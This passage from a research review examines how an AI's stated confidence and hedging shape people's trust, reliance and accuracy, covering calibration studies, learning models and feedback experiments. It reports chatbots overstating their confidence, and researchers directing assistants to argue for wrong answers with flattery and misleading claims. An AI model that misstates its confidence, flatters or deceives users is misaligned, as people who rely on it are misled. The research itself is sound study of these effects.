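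Participants liked answers with additional context best. For a claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, the added context was that Daniel Rutherford had called the gas "noxious air" that year and found that it did not support burning or breathing. The researchers meant this as a distraction, but one participant praised the style for giving facts and context quickly and simply. It did not clearly improve accuracy. Direct evidence and step-by-step reasoning did, though the paper is inconsistent about which helped more, and participants ranked both only in the middle. Advice with absurdities also raised accuracy, by about 18 points, perhaps because it still contained the true facts, but participants did not rank it highly.

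A liking for certainty only partly explains these preferences, since participants also wanted short, plain advice and disliked questions. The direct style was both short and confident but ranked only in the middle. The comparison between styles is rough because Sabouri and colleagues wrote the advice themselves and paired each style with only five claims, so a style may have done well or badly because of its claims.

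### "I'm not sure, but"

An AI can also express uncertainty in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people give lower ratings to advisers who say they are unsure.

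The exact phrase makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question after different openings:

| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
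| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained that way.

At 4%, users treat "I'm not sure" almost as an instruction to ignore the answer. Ignoring it is a mistake if the answer is still better than the user's own guess, as low-confidence advice apparently was, on average, in the puzzle experiment.

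Users may rate AI advice higher when it is moderately hedged than when it is fully certain, at least in one word game. In an experiment, an AI helped 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players guess which words a clue refers to. The researchers varied how much uncertainty the AI's wording expressed. Medium uncertainty produced higher trust, satisfaction and performance than either low or high uncertainty, whether or not the AI's suggestions were accurate.

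Other results were the opposite. In the puzzle experiment, people rated advice labeled "medium" less useful than advice labeled "high". In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people believed "somewhat sure" answers less than "sure" ones. Belief and satisfaction are different measures, and someone can believe a hedged answer a little less but like the adviser more for its honesty. The task may also matter, because doubt seems more natural about a Codenames clue, which depends on what another player had in mind, than about a logic puzzle. Testing the same hedges on both kinds of task would help settle this.

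The effect of hedging on accuracy also depends on the task. A user who rejects an AI's wrong answer to a two-option question is left with the right one, but with four options the user must still choose among three, only one of which is right. In one experiment with four-option questions, hesitant wording from an AI did not detectably improve accuracy.

### How well models' stated confidence fits their accuracy

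Hedging is informative only if it falls mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' default explanations did not hedge this way, even though the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer text that sounds convincing. Alternatively, a model that has already written an answer may produce whatever explanation best fits it, much as people find more reasons for a choice after making it.

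Asking a model how confident it is doesn't reliably show how accurate its answers are. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* describes a comparison of people and chatbots on trivia, predictions and image recognition. The chatbots often overestimated their performance. After doing badly, people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots often became more overconfident. A version of Gemini did worst but estimated that it had done best, while ChatGPT's calibration was closer to that of people.

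Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the stated confidence of Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o responded less to question difficulty than people's confidence does. The models' stated confidence also changed when the researchers told them to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. A user who asks a chatbot to "answer as a doctor" may therefore change how sure it sounds.

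Overconfidence is common in these results but not universal. Internal confidence was too high for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on the multiple-choice questions, but somewhat too low for GPT-4o-mini on trivia. A single calibration score is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a model is on other kinds of question, or when its confidence is measured another way.

Evidence on more recent models is mixed. In the studies described earlier, GPT-5's confidence ratings were informative on simple either-or tasks, while GPT-5-mini's confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Newer models have since replaced both and may be better or worse calibrated.

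## What changes when people see whether the advice was right

Participants in the puzzle experiment never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't consider the AI's record when rating its usefulness. *Outcome feedback* means telling people, after they decide, whether the advice was right, which lets them compare an adviser's stated confidence with its accuracy. Most experiments with feedback have measured trust, credibility or reliance, so they provide only indirect evidence about usefulness ratings.

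### Witnesses whose mistakes come to light

The earliest of these experiments tested whether a mistake damages a court witness's credibility more when the witness was sure (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*). Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. A key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also turned out to be wrong by an hour and a half about when a campus thief left the victim's room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no such mistake, but less credible when there was.

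In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so people were drawing a general conclusion about how far to trust each witness's confidence.

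That conclusion is reasonable. Suppose half of the witnesses who claim to be 95% sure are calibrated, and the other half are right only 60% of the time. Calibrated witnesses make a mistake 5% of the time and the others 40%, so one mistake lowers the chance that a witness is calibrated from 50% to 11%. If they had all claimed to be 60% sure, both kinds of witness would make mistakes equally often, and a mistake would not change that chance.

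MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments in 2008 on opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed, and witnesses gained credibility by showing good calibration. Tenney (2011), in *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, calls the underlying idea the *presumption of calibration*. People assume that a speaker's confidence is justified until they get evidence about it, and then go by the evidence. Without feedback, both this idea and the confidence heuristic predict that people will favour confident advisers. Their predictions differ only once people can see the adviser's record.

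### When confidence stops paying

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested this with advisers whose record people could see. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser then gave a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it, and participants could revise their estimates. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the advisers had seen full-body pictures.

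Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who was either about 95% or about 30% sure, and either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these. On the last five photographs, the advice was always right but came without a confidence figure, and there was no feedback. At the end, participants rated the adviser on six qualities such as competence and reliability, which the researchers averaged into a credibility score:

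| | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% sure | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% sure | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the scores of advisers who had been right and lowered the scores of those who had been wrong. On average, advisers whose confidence matched their record scored 0.47 points higher than those whose confidence did not. Confident advisers scored 0.15 points lower than unsure ones, but that difference could be due to chance. In the puzzle experiment, where people got no feedback, the confidence label had mattered far more than whether it matched the adviser's record.

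But accuracy mattered most, with a difference of 1.31 points. The adviser who was right but only 30% sure was badly underconfident, yet scored well above the adviser who was wrong and 30% sure. "Calibration trumps confidence" is therefore an incomplete summary of these ratings, because it leaves out accuracy.

On the last five photographs, people relied more on advisers who had been right (weight of advice 0.84) than on those who had been wrong (0.54), and the advisers' earlier confidence made no clear difference. Although people rated the sure-but-wrong adviser worst, they didn't clearly rely on that adviser less than on the unsure-but-wrong one. They still moved more than halfway towards the advice of advisers who had been wrong all five times, perhaps because they knew that the advisers had seen better pictures.

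In the second study, 377 people each saw five photographs. After each one, some learned how accurate the adviser had been, some did not, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket. An accurate estimate earned at most two tickets.

| Feedback | Credibility: sure adviser | Credibility: unsure adviser | Weight of advice: sure | Weight of advice: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
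| None | 3.54 | 3.20 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | no clear difference | no clear difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, sure and unsure advisers did not differ statistically significantly on either measure. Without it, sure advisers did better on both, and participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, rating the accuracy of both at 3.2.

When participants had to pay for feedback, confident advisers regained their influence. Only 44% of participants ever bought any. Those with a confident adviser bought it 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unsure one. People therefore checked less often on the advisers whose overconfidence could mislead them most. Declining to buy may still have been reasonable, because the feedback came after the final estimate, so it could help only with the remaining photographs, and it cost half the maximum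 payment for one photograph.

These advisers were also extreme. If a calibrated adviser is 95% sure of each of five answers, all five will be wrong only about once in three million times. Anyone who saw the results could tell that something was wrong, which is much harder when an AI is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

### A ten-point gap that most people missed

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps of that size in two experiments at the National University of Singapore, each with 126 people. Participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did practice tasks, answered questions about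 the AI, and then did the main tasks.

In the first experiment, participants had no help judging the AI. During practice in the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, showed them after every task whether the answers were right, and summed up the AI's performance at the end.

| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration, without and with help | Trust in its answers, without and with help | Advice adopted, without help | Gain in accuracy, without help |
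|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29%, 76% | 5.0, 4.4 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | (well calibrated) | 5.2, 5.0 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26%, 74% | 5.2, 4.4 | 70% | 7.2 points |

Without help, few people recognised the miscalibration. Trust did not differ clearly between the groups, but people adopted the overconfident AI's advice more often and the underconfident AI's less often, as one would expect if they took the percentages at face value. Both kinds of miscalibration reduced their improvement by about 5 points.

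If an AI always stated 80% confidence but was right 70% of the time, even an expert using a standard statistical test (one-sided, at the 5% level) would need about 110 answers to detect the gap four times out of five.

Even though the researchers had told them about the miscalibration, only about three quarters of the people who got help recognised it. The help combined disclosure with feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback alone would have worked. Li and colleagues also didn't randomly assign people to get help or not, but ran the second experiment after the first and compared the two.

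The help also made people trust the miscalibrated AIs' answers less, although these were as accurate as before. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and they kept rejecting good advice from the underconfident AI. Their overall results did not clearly improve. The ideal response to an AI that understates its confidence is to rely on it more, yet people who learned that its percentages were too low trusted its answers less. They seem to have treated miscalibration as a general fault rather than as an error they could correct for.

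### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

People can learn such corrections if the pattern is clear and feedback is immediate. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people for a 50-round task. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence figure rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. Each correct judgement earned one cent.

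In fact, there were the same number of dots in each colour, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and participants could do better than chance only by learning what its confidence figures meant. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the AI. The typical confidence figures in the table are the medians implied by the distributions the researchers used.

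| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

To explain this learning, Li and Steyvers model how people translate the AI's stated confidence c into the chance v that they think it is right:

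log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Both sides use *log-odds*, a scale on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. The model has two parameters:

- *Baseline trust*, b, raises or lowers the perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. An AI that understates its confidence calls for a higher b.
- *Confidence sensitivity*, w, is how strongly perceived accuracy responds to the confidence figure. At zero, the person ignores the figure, and below zero, they read high confidence as a sign of error.

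Someone who takes every percentage at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Participants started, on average, with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, which means they expected the AI to be right 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence and 89% of the time when it stated 90%. They initially took high stated confidence nearly at face value, much as the presumption of calibration predicts.

After each round, the model compares the outcome g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the person's expectation. The *prediction error* is g − v, and it changes both parameters:

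new b = b + α(b) × (g − v)

new w = w + α(w) × (g − v) × log[c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates α(b) and α(w) set how far one outcome moves each parameter, and they depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. This update is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning in animals.

An average participant in the overconfident-AI group might see the AI state 90% confidence and be wrong. The estimated learning rates after a wrong answer in this group were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w.

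1. The expected accuracy was 89%, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
2. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19.
3. Confidence sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.59.
4. The next time the AI states 90%, the person expects it to be right 82% of the time, down from 89%. At a stated 50%, the expectation falls from 65% to 55%.

One confident mistake therefore lowers trust in both the AI's confident answers and its unsure ones, and slightly more in the unsure ones. If the AI had been right, the expectation at 90% would have risen only to 92%, because a correct answer would have been less surprising.

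By the last round, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Confidence sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 with the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs. People had learned how confident the overconfident AI had to be before its answers were more likely to be right than wrong. The trust and sensitivity values imply that they expected its answers at 50% confidence to be right only about 13% of the time and those at 90% to be right about 99% of the time.

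Participants found the reversed AI much harder to judge. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of those who worked with it still correctly judged no more than 60% of answers, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those who succeeded ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to read high confidence as a warning. Those who failed had also started with a positive sensitivity but ended at 0.01, so they had apparently stopped believing the confidence figures without discovering that they could use them in reverse. Li and Steyvers instead describe them as resistant to changing their initial beliefs.

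The task made learning unusually easy because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of the answers correctly. The "standard" AI was not calibrated in the usual sense, since the distributions in the paper imply that more than 99% of its answers at 70% confidence were right. The confidence of the real models that Steyvers and colleagues tested was a much weaker guide to whether an answer was right, so users would learn less from each outcome. On the other hand, participants had no knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer, whereas users often do. Li and Steyvers acknowledge this, and expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

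### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied reliance without feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

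In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had been most confidently right about, so the AI was always arguing for a wrong answer. The table gives the share who ended up agreeing with the AI on that last question:

| Experiment | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1: with feedback (123 people) | 95% | 61% |
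| 2: without feedback (128 people) | 90% | 89% |
| 3: with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| 3: without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because feedback was randomly assigned among the 203 people who had conversations with the AI.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it only when they see mistakes. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, since feedback hardly changed reliance on the good assistant but sharply reduced reliance on the bad one. The third fits less well, because feedback raised agreement with the good assistant by 29 points and lowered agreement with the bad one by 27.

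This also shows that learning from an adviser's record can mislead people. After the assistant had been right four times, two thirds of participants gave up a correct answer, which they had been 95% sure of on average, for the assistant's wrong one. They had learned from feedback how often the assistant was right, but that didn't help them notice its first mistake.

Even without feedback, people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the first two experiments combined, during the first conversation, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Across all four experiments, this advantage for the truth was about 17 points among people who had been 90% sure of their own answer, but only about 1 point among those who had been 50% sure. People could sometimes resist a false argument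 when they knew the subject well, but they are more likely to ask an AI about subjects they don't know.

After the last conversation, participants also rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant in a real situation. With feedback, the assistant that was always wrong scored 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the one that was always right. Without feedback, the scores were 3.9 and 4.5, a difference that could be chance. Participants without feedback suspected that the always-wrong assistant made somewhat more mistakes (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not make them less likely to agree with it.

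### Advice without confidence or feedback

Making more decisions doesn't seem to make up for a lack of feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge the same 160 photographs that Caplin and colleagues had used. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here whatever produces the AI's advice.) For each photograph, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. The verdict came without a confidence figure, and the published procedure includes no feedback between rounds.

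Participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, if estimates above 50% are counted as "over 21", but the AI alone was right 76.3% of the time. Participants used the AI's advice in much the same way in both halves of the experiment.

People with a strong opinion barely changed their estimate when the AI's verdict agreed with it, but changed it a lot when the verdict contradicted it. Those who gave at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21 had an average estimate of 2.5%, which rose to 32% if the AI's verdict was "over". Those who had been close to 50% but leaning towards "under" moved by only about 8 points. A simple rule describes this well. People keep their estimate if the verdict agrees with their opinion, and otherwise move it 56% of the way towards 50%. For the first group, the rule predicts a rise from 2.5% to 29%.

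Bayes' rule gives a very different pattern. The AI said "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.75. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, an estimate of 2.5% should rise to only about 7%, and one of 45% should rise to 69%. By this standard, participants changed their estimates too much when they were sure and too little when they were unsure. The large changes may still have been sensible, because someone who states 2.5% is often overconfident and has reason to reconsider when the AI disagrees.

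Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them in every round how often it recognised people over and under 21. The information made little difference. At the end, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the others at 67%, and the two groups revised their estimates in similar ways. A published accuracy figure may therefore be a poor substitute for seeing whether the advice was right.

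### When outcomes arrive late or never

Outside the laboratory, feedback is rarely as quick and clear as in the dot task. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice, and some questions about history, politics or relationships never get a definite answer.

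In Li and Steyvers's model, a person who never learns the outcome has no prediction error, so their trust stays at its starting level. With the average starting values, a new user of Always-95 would expect it to be right 93% of the time, instead of 70%, and would still expect this after a thousand answers without feedback.

People learn slowly from occasional feedback. If a user learns the outcome of only one answer in twenty, detecting a ten-point gap takes 2,200 answers instead of 110. The outcomes people see can also mislead them. Suppose the cough medicine causes a serious reaction in one in 50 people who take it with blood-pressure tablets. If 50 people take both on the AI's advice, about 49 will feel fine and may conclude that the answer was right.

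Where outcomes take a long time to appear, as in much of medicine, staff could practise on old cases with known results. The practice may not need to be long, since participants in the dot task finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes. But the practice in Li and colleagues' second experiment made people better at recognising miscalibration without clearly improving their decisions, so training would have to teach staff how to adjust for an AI's confidence as well as to doubt it.

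They might also have to repeat the training whenever the AI changed. Between their third and fourth experiments, Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On comparable questions, the new model used flattery in 8% of conversations, down from 40%. When it argued for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, up from 66%. A user who had learned to treat the old model's flattery as a warning sign would have seen that sign much less often with the new one.

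## Usefulness ratings compared with reliance and results

Collecting a usefulness rating takes a few seconds, but measuring whether advice improved a decision requires known outcomes and a baseline. Ratings can replace that measurement only if people give higher ratings to advice that they follow and benefit from. The logic-puzzle experiment is one of the few that measured ratings, reliance and benefit together. In most other studies, participants rated something related, such as their trust in the AI, their confidence in their own answer or how well they thought they had done. These ratings have the same weakness as usefulness ratings, because people often give them without knowing whether the advice was right.

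### Forecasts that changed decisions but not trust

Nizri and colleagues tested whether better calibration changes what people do. In their rain task, for each of 20 days, participants saw a forecast, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7. In a second task, participants played bank officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, both before and after seeing the predicted chance that the borrower would repay it.

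Each participant saw one of five versions of the model, with 30 people per version in the rain task and 35 in the loan task:

- *Uncalibrated:* the neural network's own probabilities.
- *Calibrated:* the same probabilities after rescaling, which removed nearly all of their calibration error.
- *Calibrated and corrected:* the calibrated probabilities, adjusted again for the way people perceive probabilities.
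- *Uncalibrated and corrected:* the network's own probabilities with the same adjustment.
- *Random:* probabilities like those in the calibrated and corrected version, but with outcomes picked at random, so that the forecasts were worthless.

The correction comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are, and very low ones higher. A *weighting function* turns a stated probability p into the probability w(p) that people act on:

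w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, there is no distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. For a forecast of 90%, this gives:

w(0.9) = 0.928 / (0.928 + 0.195)^1.41 = 0.79

People would therefore treat 90% as 79%, and 10% as 17%. The correction applies the formula in reverse, so the displayed forecasts are deliberately more extreme than the real chances. If the real chance is 80%, the model has to display about 91% for people to act on 80%. Nizri and colleagues used an approximate formula that goes further, displaying 94% for a real chance of 80% and nearly 100% for one of 90%.

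The researchers measured reliance by the correlation between each participant's decisions and the forecasts. Calibration alone made almost no difference to reliance. In the rain task, people followed the calibrated and corrected forecasts significantly more closely than any of the others. The same was true in the loan task, except that people followed the uncalibrated and corrected forecasts about as closely.

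Trust ratings were lowest for the random version and did not differ significantly between the other four. The ratings therefore reflected the difference between a worthless forecaster and the rest, but not a change that affected people's decisions. With only 30 to 35 people per version, however, the study could have missed a small difference in trust. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' first experiment in Singapore, people adopted an overconfident AI's advice more often without clearly trusting it more.

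The correlation may also overstate how much people's behaviour changed. The correction pushes the displayed probabilities further apart, and a wider spread can raise a correlation even if people respond to each number as before. The random version had a similar spread and a lower correlation, but this doesn't rule out an effect of spread, because people who used that version saw the forecasts fail and had good reason to ignore them.

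People can also follow a forecast more closely without benefiting from it. In the loan task, participants gained or lost up to 10 cents on each decision, so their bonuses would show how well they did. Nizri and colleagues report only the overall average, 31 cents for 20 loans.

### How exaggerated confidence can improve accuracy

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) measured whether exaggerating an AI's confidence made people more accurate. Participants answered 32 either-or questions in one of four tasks: naming the period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing a person's income from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could move their mark. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer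 of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

In a first round, with 49 to 79 people per task, participants left their mark where it was about half the time. The researchers used these data to train a model of when people move their mark and how far. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate according to this model. In terms of log-odds, where 50% is 0, the change was:

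displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

The formula applies to the answer that the AI favours, so the recommendation never changes. If α and β are both 1, an AI with 80% confidence displays 92%, and one with confidence barely above 50% displays 73%. The best β was large, so the exaggeration was substantial even when the AI's confidence was close to 50%.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities with exaggerated confidence.

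The explanation is that people gave good advice too little weight, and the exaggeration made them use it more. A simple model shows when this helps. Suppose someone is right a share h of the time alone, the AI is right a share a of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a share s of their disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, then:

final accuracy = h + s × (a − h)

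Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and an AI 80%. If exaggerated confidence makes the person switch to the AI's answer 60% of the time instead of 40%, their accuracy rises from 71% to 74%. If the AI is right only 50% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy from 59% to 56%, because wrong advice also becomes more persuasive.

In all four tasks, the advice was more accurate than the people who received it. Its lead was largest for paintings (90% against 64%), followed by cities (87% against 71%), which fits the larger gain for paintings, although the groups were small. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not learn that the AI was exaggerating. The dot task showed that people can learn to discount an overconfident AI when they see the outcomes. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, who may know more than the AI, and they say their method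 can mislead users and is not yet suitable for practical use.

The AI was also better at the logic puzzles than its users, which is partly why the confident advice that they rated higher also improved their accuracy more. With a weaker AI, people might well still prefer confident advice, but following it would make them less accurate.

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people identify objects in 192 distorted images. Each person had help from an image classifier that was worse than, about as good as, or better than the average person. Some people saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw its confidence in each of 16 possible answers, shown as shades of green.

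| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as good | +41% | no clear effect |
| Better than people | −30% | +14% |

At these odds, someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 54% of the time with the worst classifier and about 63% with the best. People relied more on the worst classifier than on the best and did worse with it, even though they saw the right answer after every image. This is presumably because the best classifier let them see which answers were doubtful. A high rate of reliance, like a high usefulness rating, therefore doesn't prove that advice helps.

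Tejeda Lemus and colleagues note that the worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so either its low accuracy or its misleading confidence could have caused the harm. The display may also have encouraged switching by suggesting several answers instead of one.

### Better answers now or better judgement later

An AI that overstates its confidence can improve the answers people give with its help, but one that understates its confidence may be better for teaching them to judge for themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the chance that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells with feedback on the right answers. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgement. In the final phase, they judged cells without the AI or feedback.

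The AI was 94% accurate for all three groups, but its original probabilities greatly understated that accuracy. One group saw the original probabilities, a second saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only the verdict. The calibration error in the table is the first part of the Brier score.

| What people saw | AI's calibration error | People's error before | People's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
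| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | little changed |
| Verdict only | – | 0.067 | little changed |

Only the people who had seen the badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Before seeing them, when these people gave a 90% chance that a cell was a blast, about 68% of such cells were blasts, according to the researchers' fitted curve. Afterwards, about 77% were. They had become more cautious in general, but had not become better than the other groups at telling which cells were hard to classify. In all three groups, the share of cells that people classified correctly rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points.

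In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, the opposite change helped: exaggerating the AI's confidence. The two results are compatible because they concern different benefits. Exaggeration made people use good advice more while they had it, whereas caution gave novices, who began by stating far too much certainty, a better example to copy once the AI was gone. *As Confidence Aligns* had found that the same tendency to copy an AI's confidence can be harmful when it makes people overconfident.

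If people rated the three displays as they rated the puzzle advice, they would rate the cautious one lowest, which was the only one that improved their calibration. This is a guess, because the main results of the blood-cell experiment concern people's judgements, not their opinions of the AI. The experiment also tested people in a single session, so the improvement may not last.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also found different benefits during and after the use of AI. People played a board game scored by the number of discs a player holds. The 111 people with an AI's help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the 100 without it, and they rated their own performance higher. In later rounds without help, they had no reliable advantage over the other group. People who had done better with the AI tended to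 do worse without it (correlation −0.31). Their high self-ratings fitted the game they had just played but would have been a poor guide to how they would do alone.

### When the AI accuses someone of lying

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, report that people followed an AI less when it sounded surer, the reverse of what the results so far suggest. They asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (surely a lie) to 50 (surely true), and participants answered on the same scale. Participants knew the detector's accuracy, which was 54% for some and 89% for others.

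On average, people's judgements were further from the detector's verdict when the detector was more confident. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people tend to reject confident AI judgements. But this distance is a misleading measure of rejection, because confident verdicts are further from the middle of the scale. Someone who starts at 0 and always moves halfway towards the verdict ends up 5 points from a verdict of 10 and 20 points from a verdict of 40. They have followed both equally, with a weight of advice of 0.5, but the larger distance looks like a stronger rejection. Participants gave no judgement before they saw the verdict, so nobody can calculate how far they moved.

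Loconte and colleagues also measured the size of the gap, ignoring its direction. With the 89% detector, the gap did not clearly depend on confidence. Since confident verdicts are more extreme, this suggests that people's judgements became more extreme with them. The gap also did not clearly depend on confidence for verdicts of "true", averaged over both detectors.

The result for accusations is more convincing. People's judgements were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's verdict when it called an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called an account true. When the verdict was "lie", the gap between people's judgements and the verdict also grew with the detector's confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have good reason not to, and hesitate to accuse someone falsely. High confidence may therefore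 persuade people less when acting on the advice would harm somebody else.

Participants also compared themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). Those with the 54% detector averaged 6.5. Those with the 89% detector averaged 6.0, only about half a point lower, so even they rated themselves slightly above the AI. But the 89% detector was better than its users at telling lies from true accounts, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with their 0.76.

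These opinions still helped to predict behaviour. People who thought more highly of themselves relative to the AI tended to depart further from its verdicts (correlation 0.34). But those with the better detector would have been more accurate if they had simply copied it.

### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

Bad advice can leave people more satisfied with a worse answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

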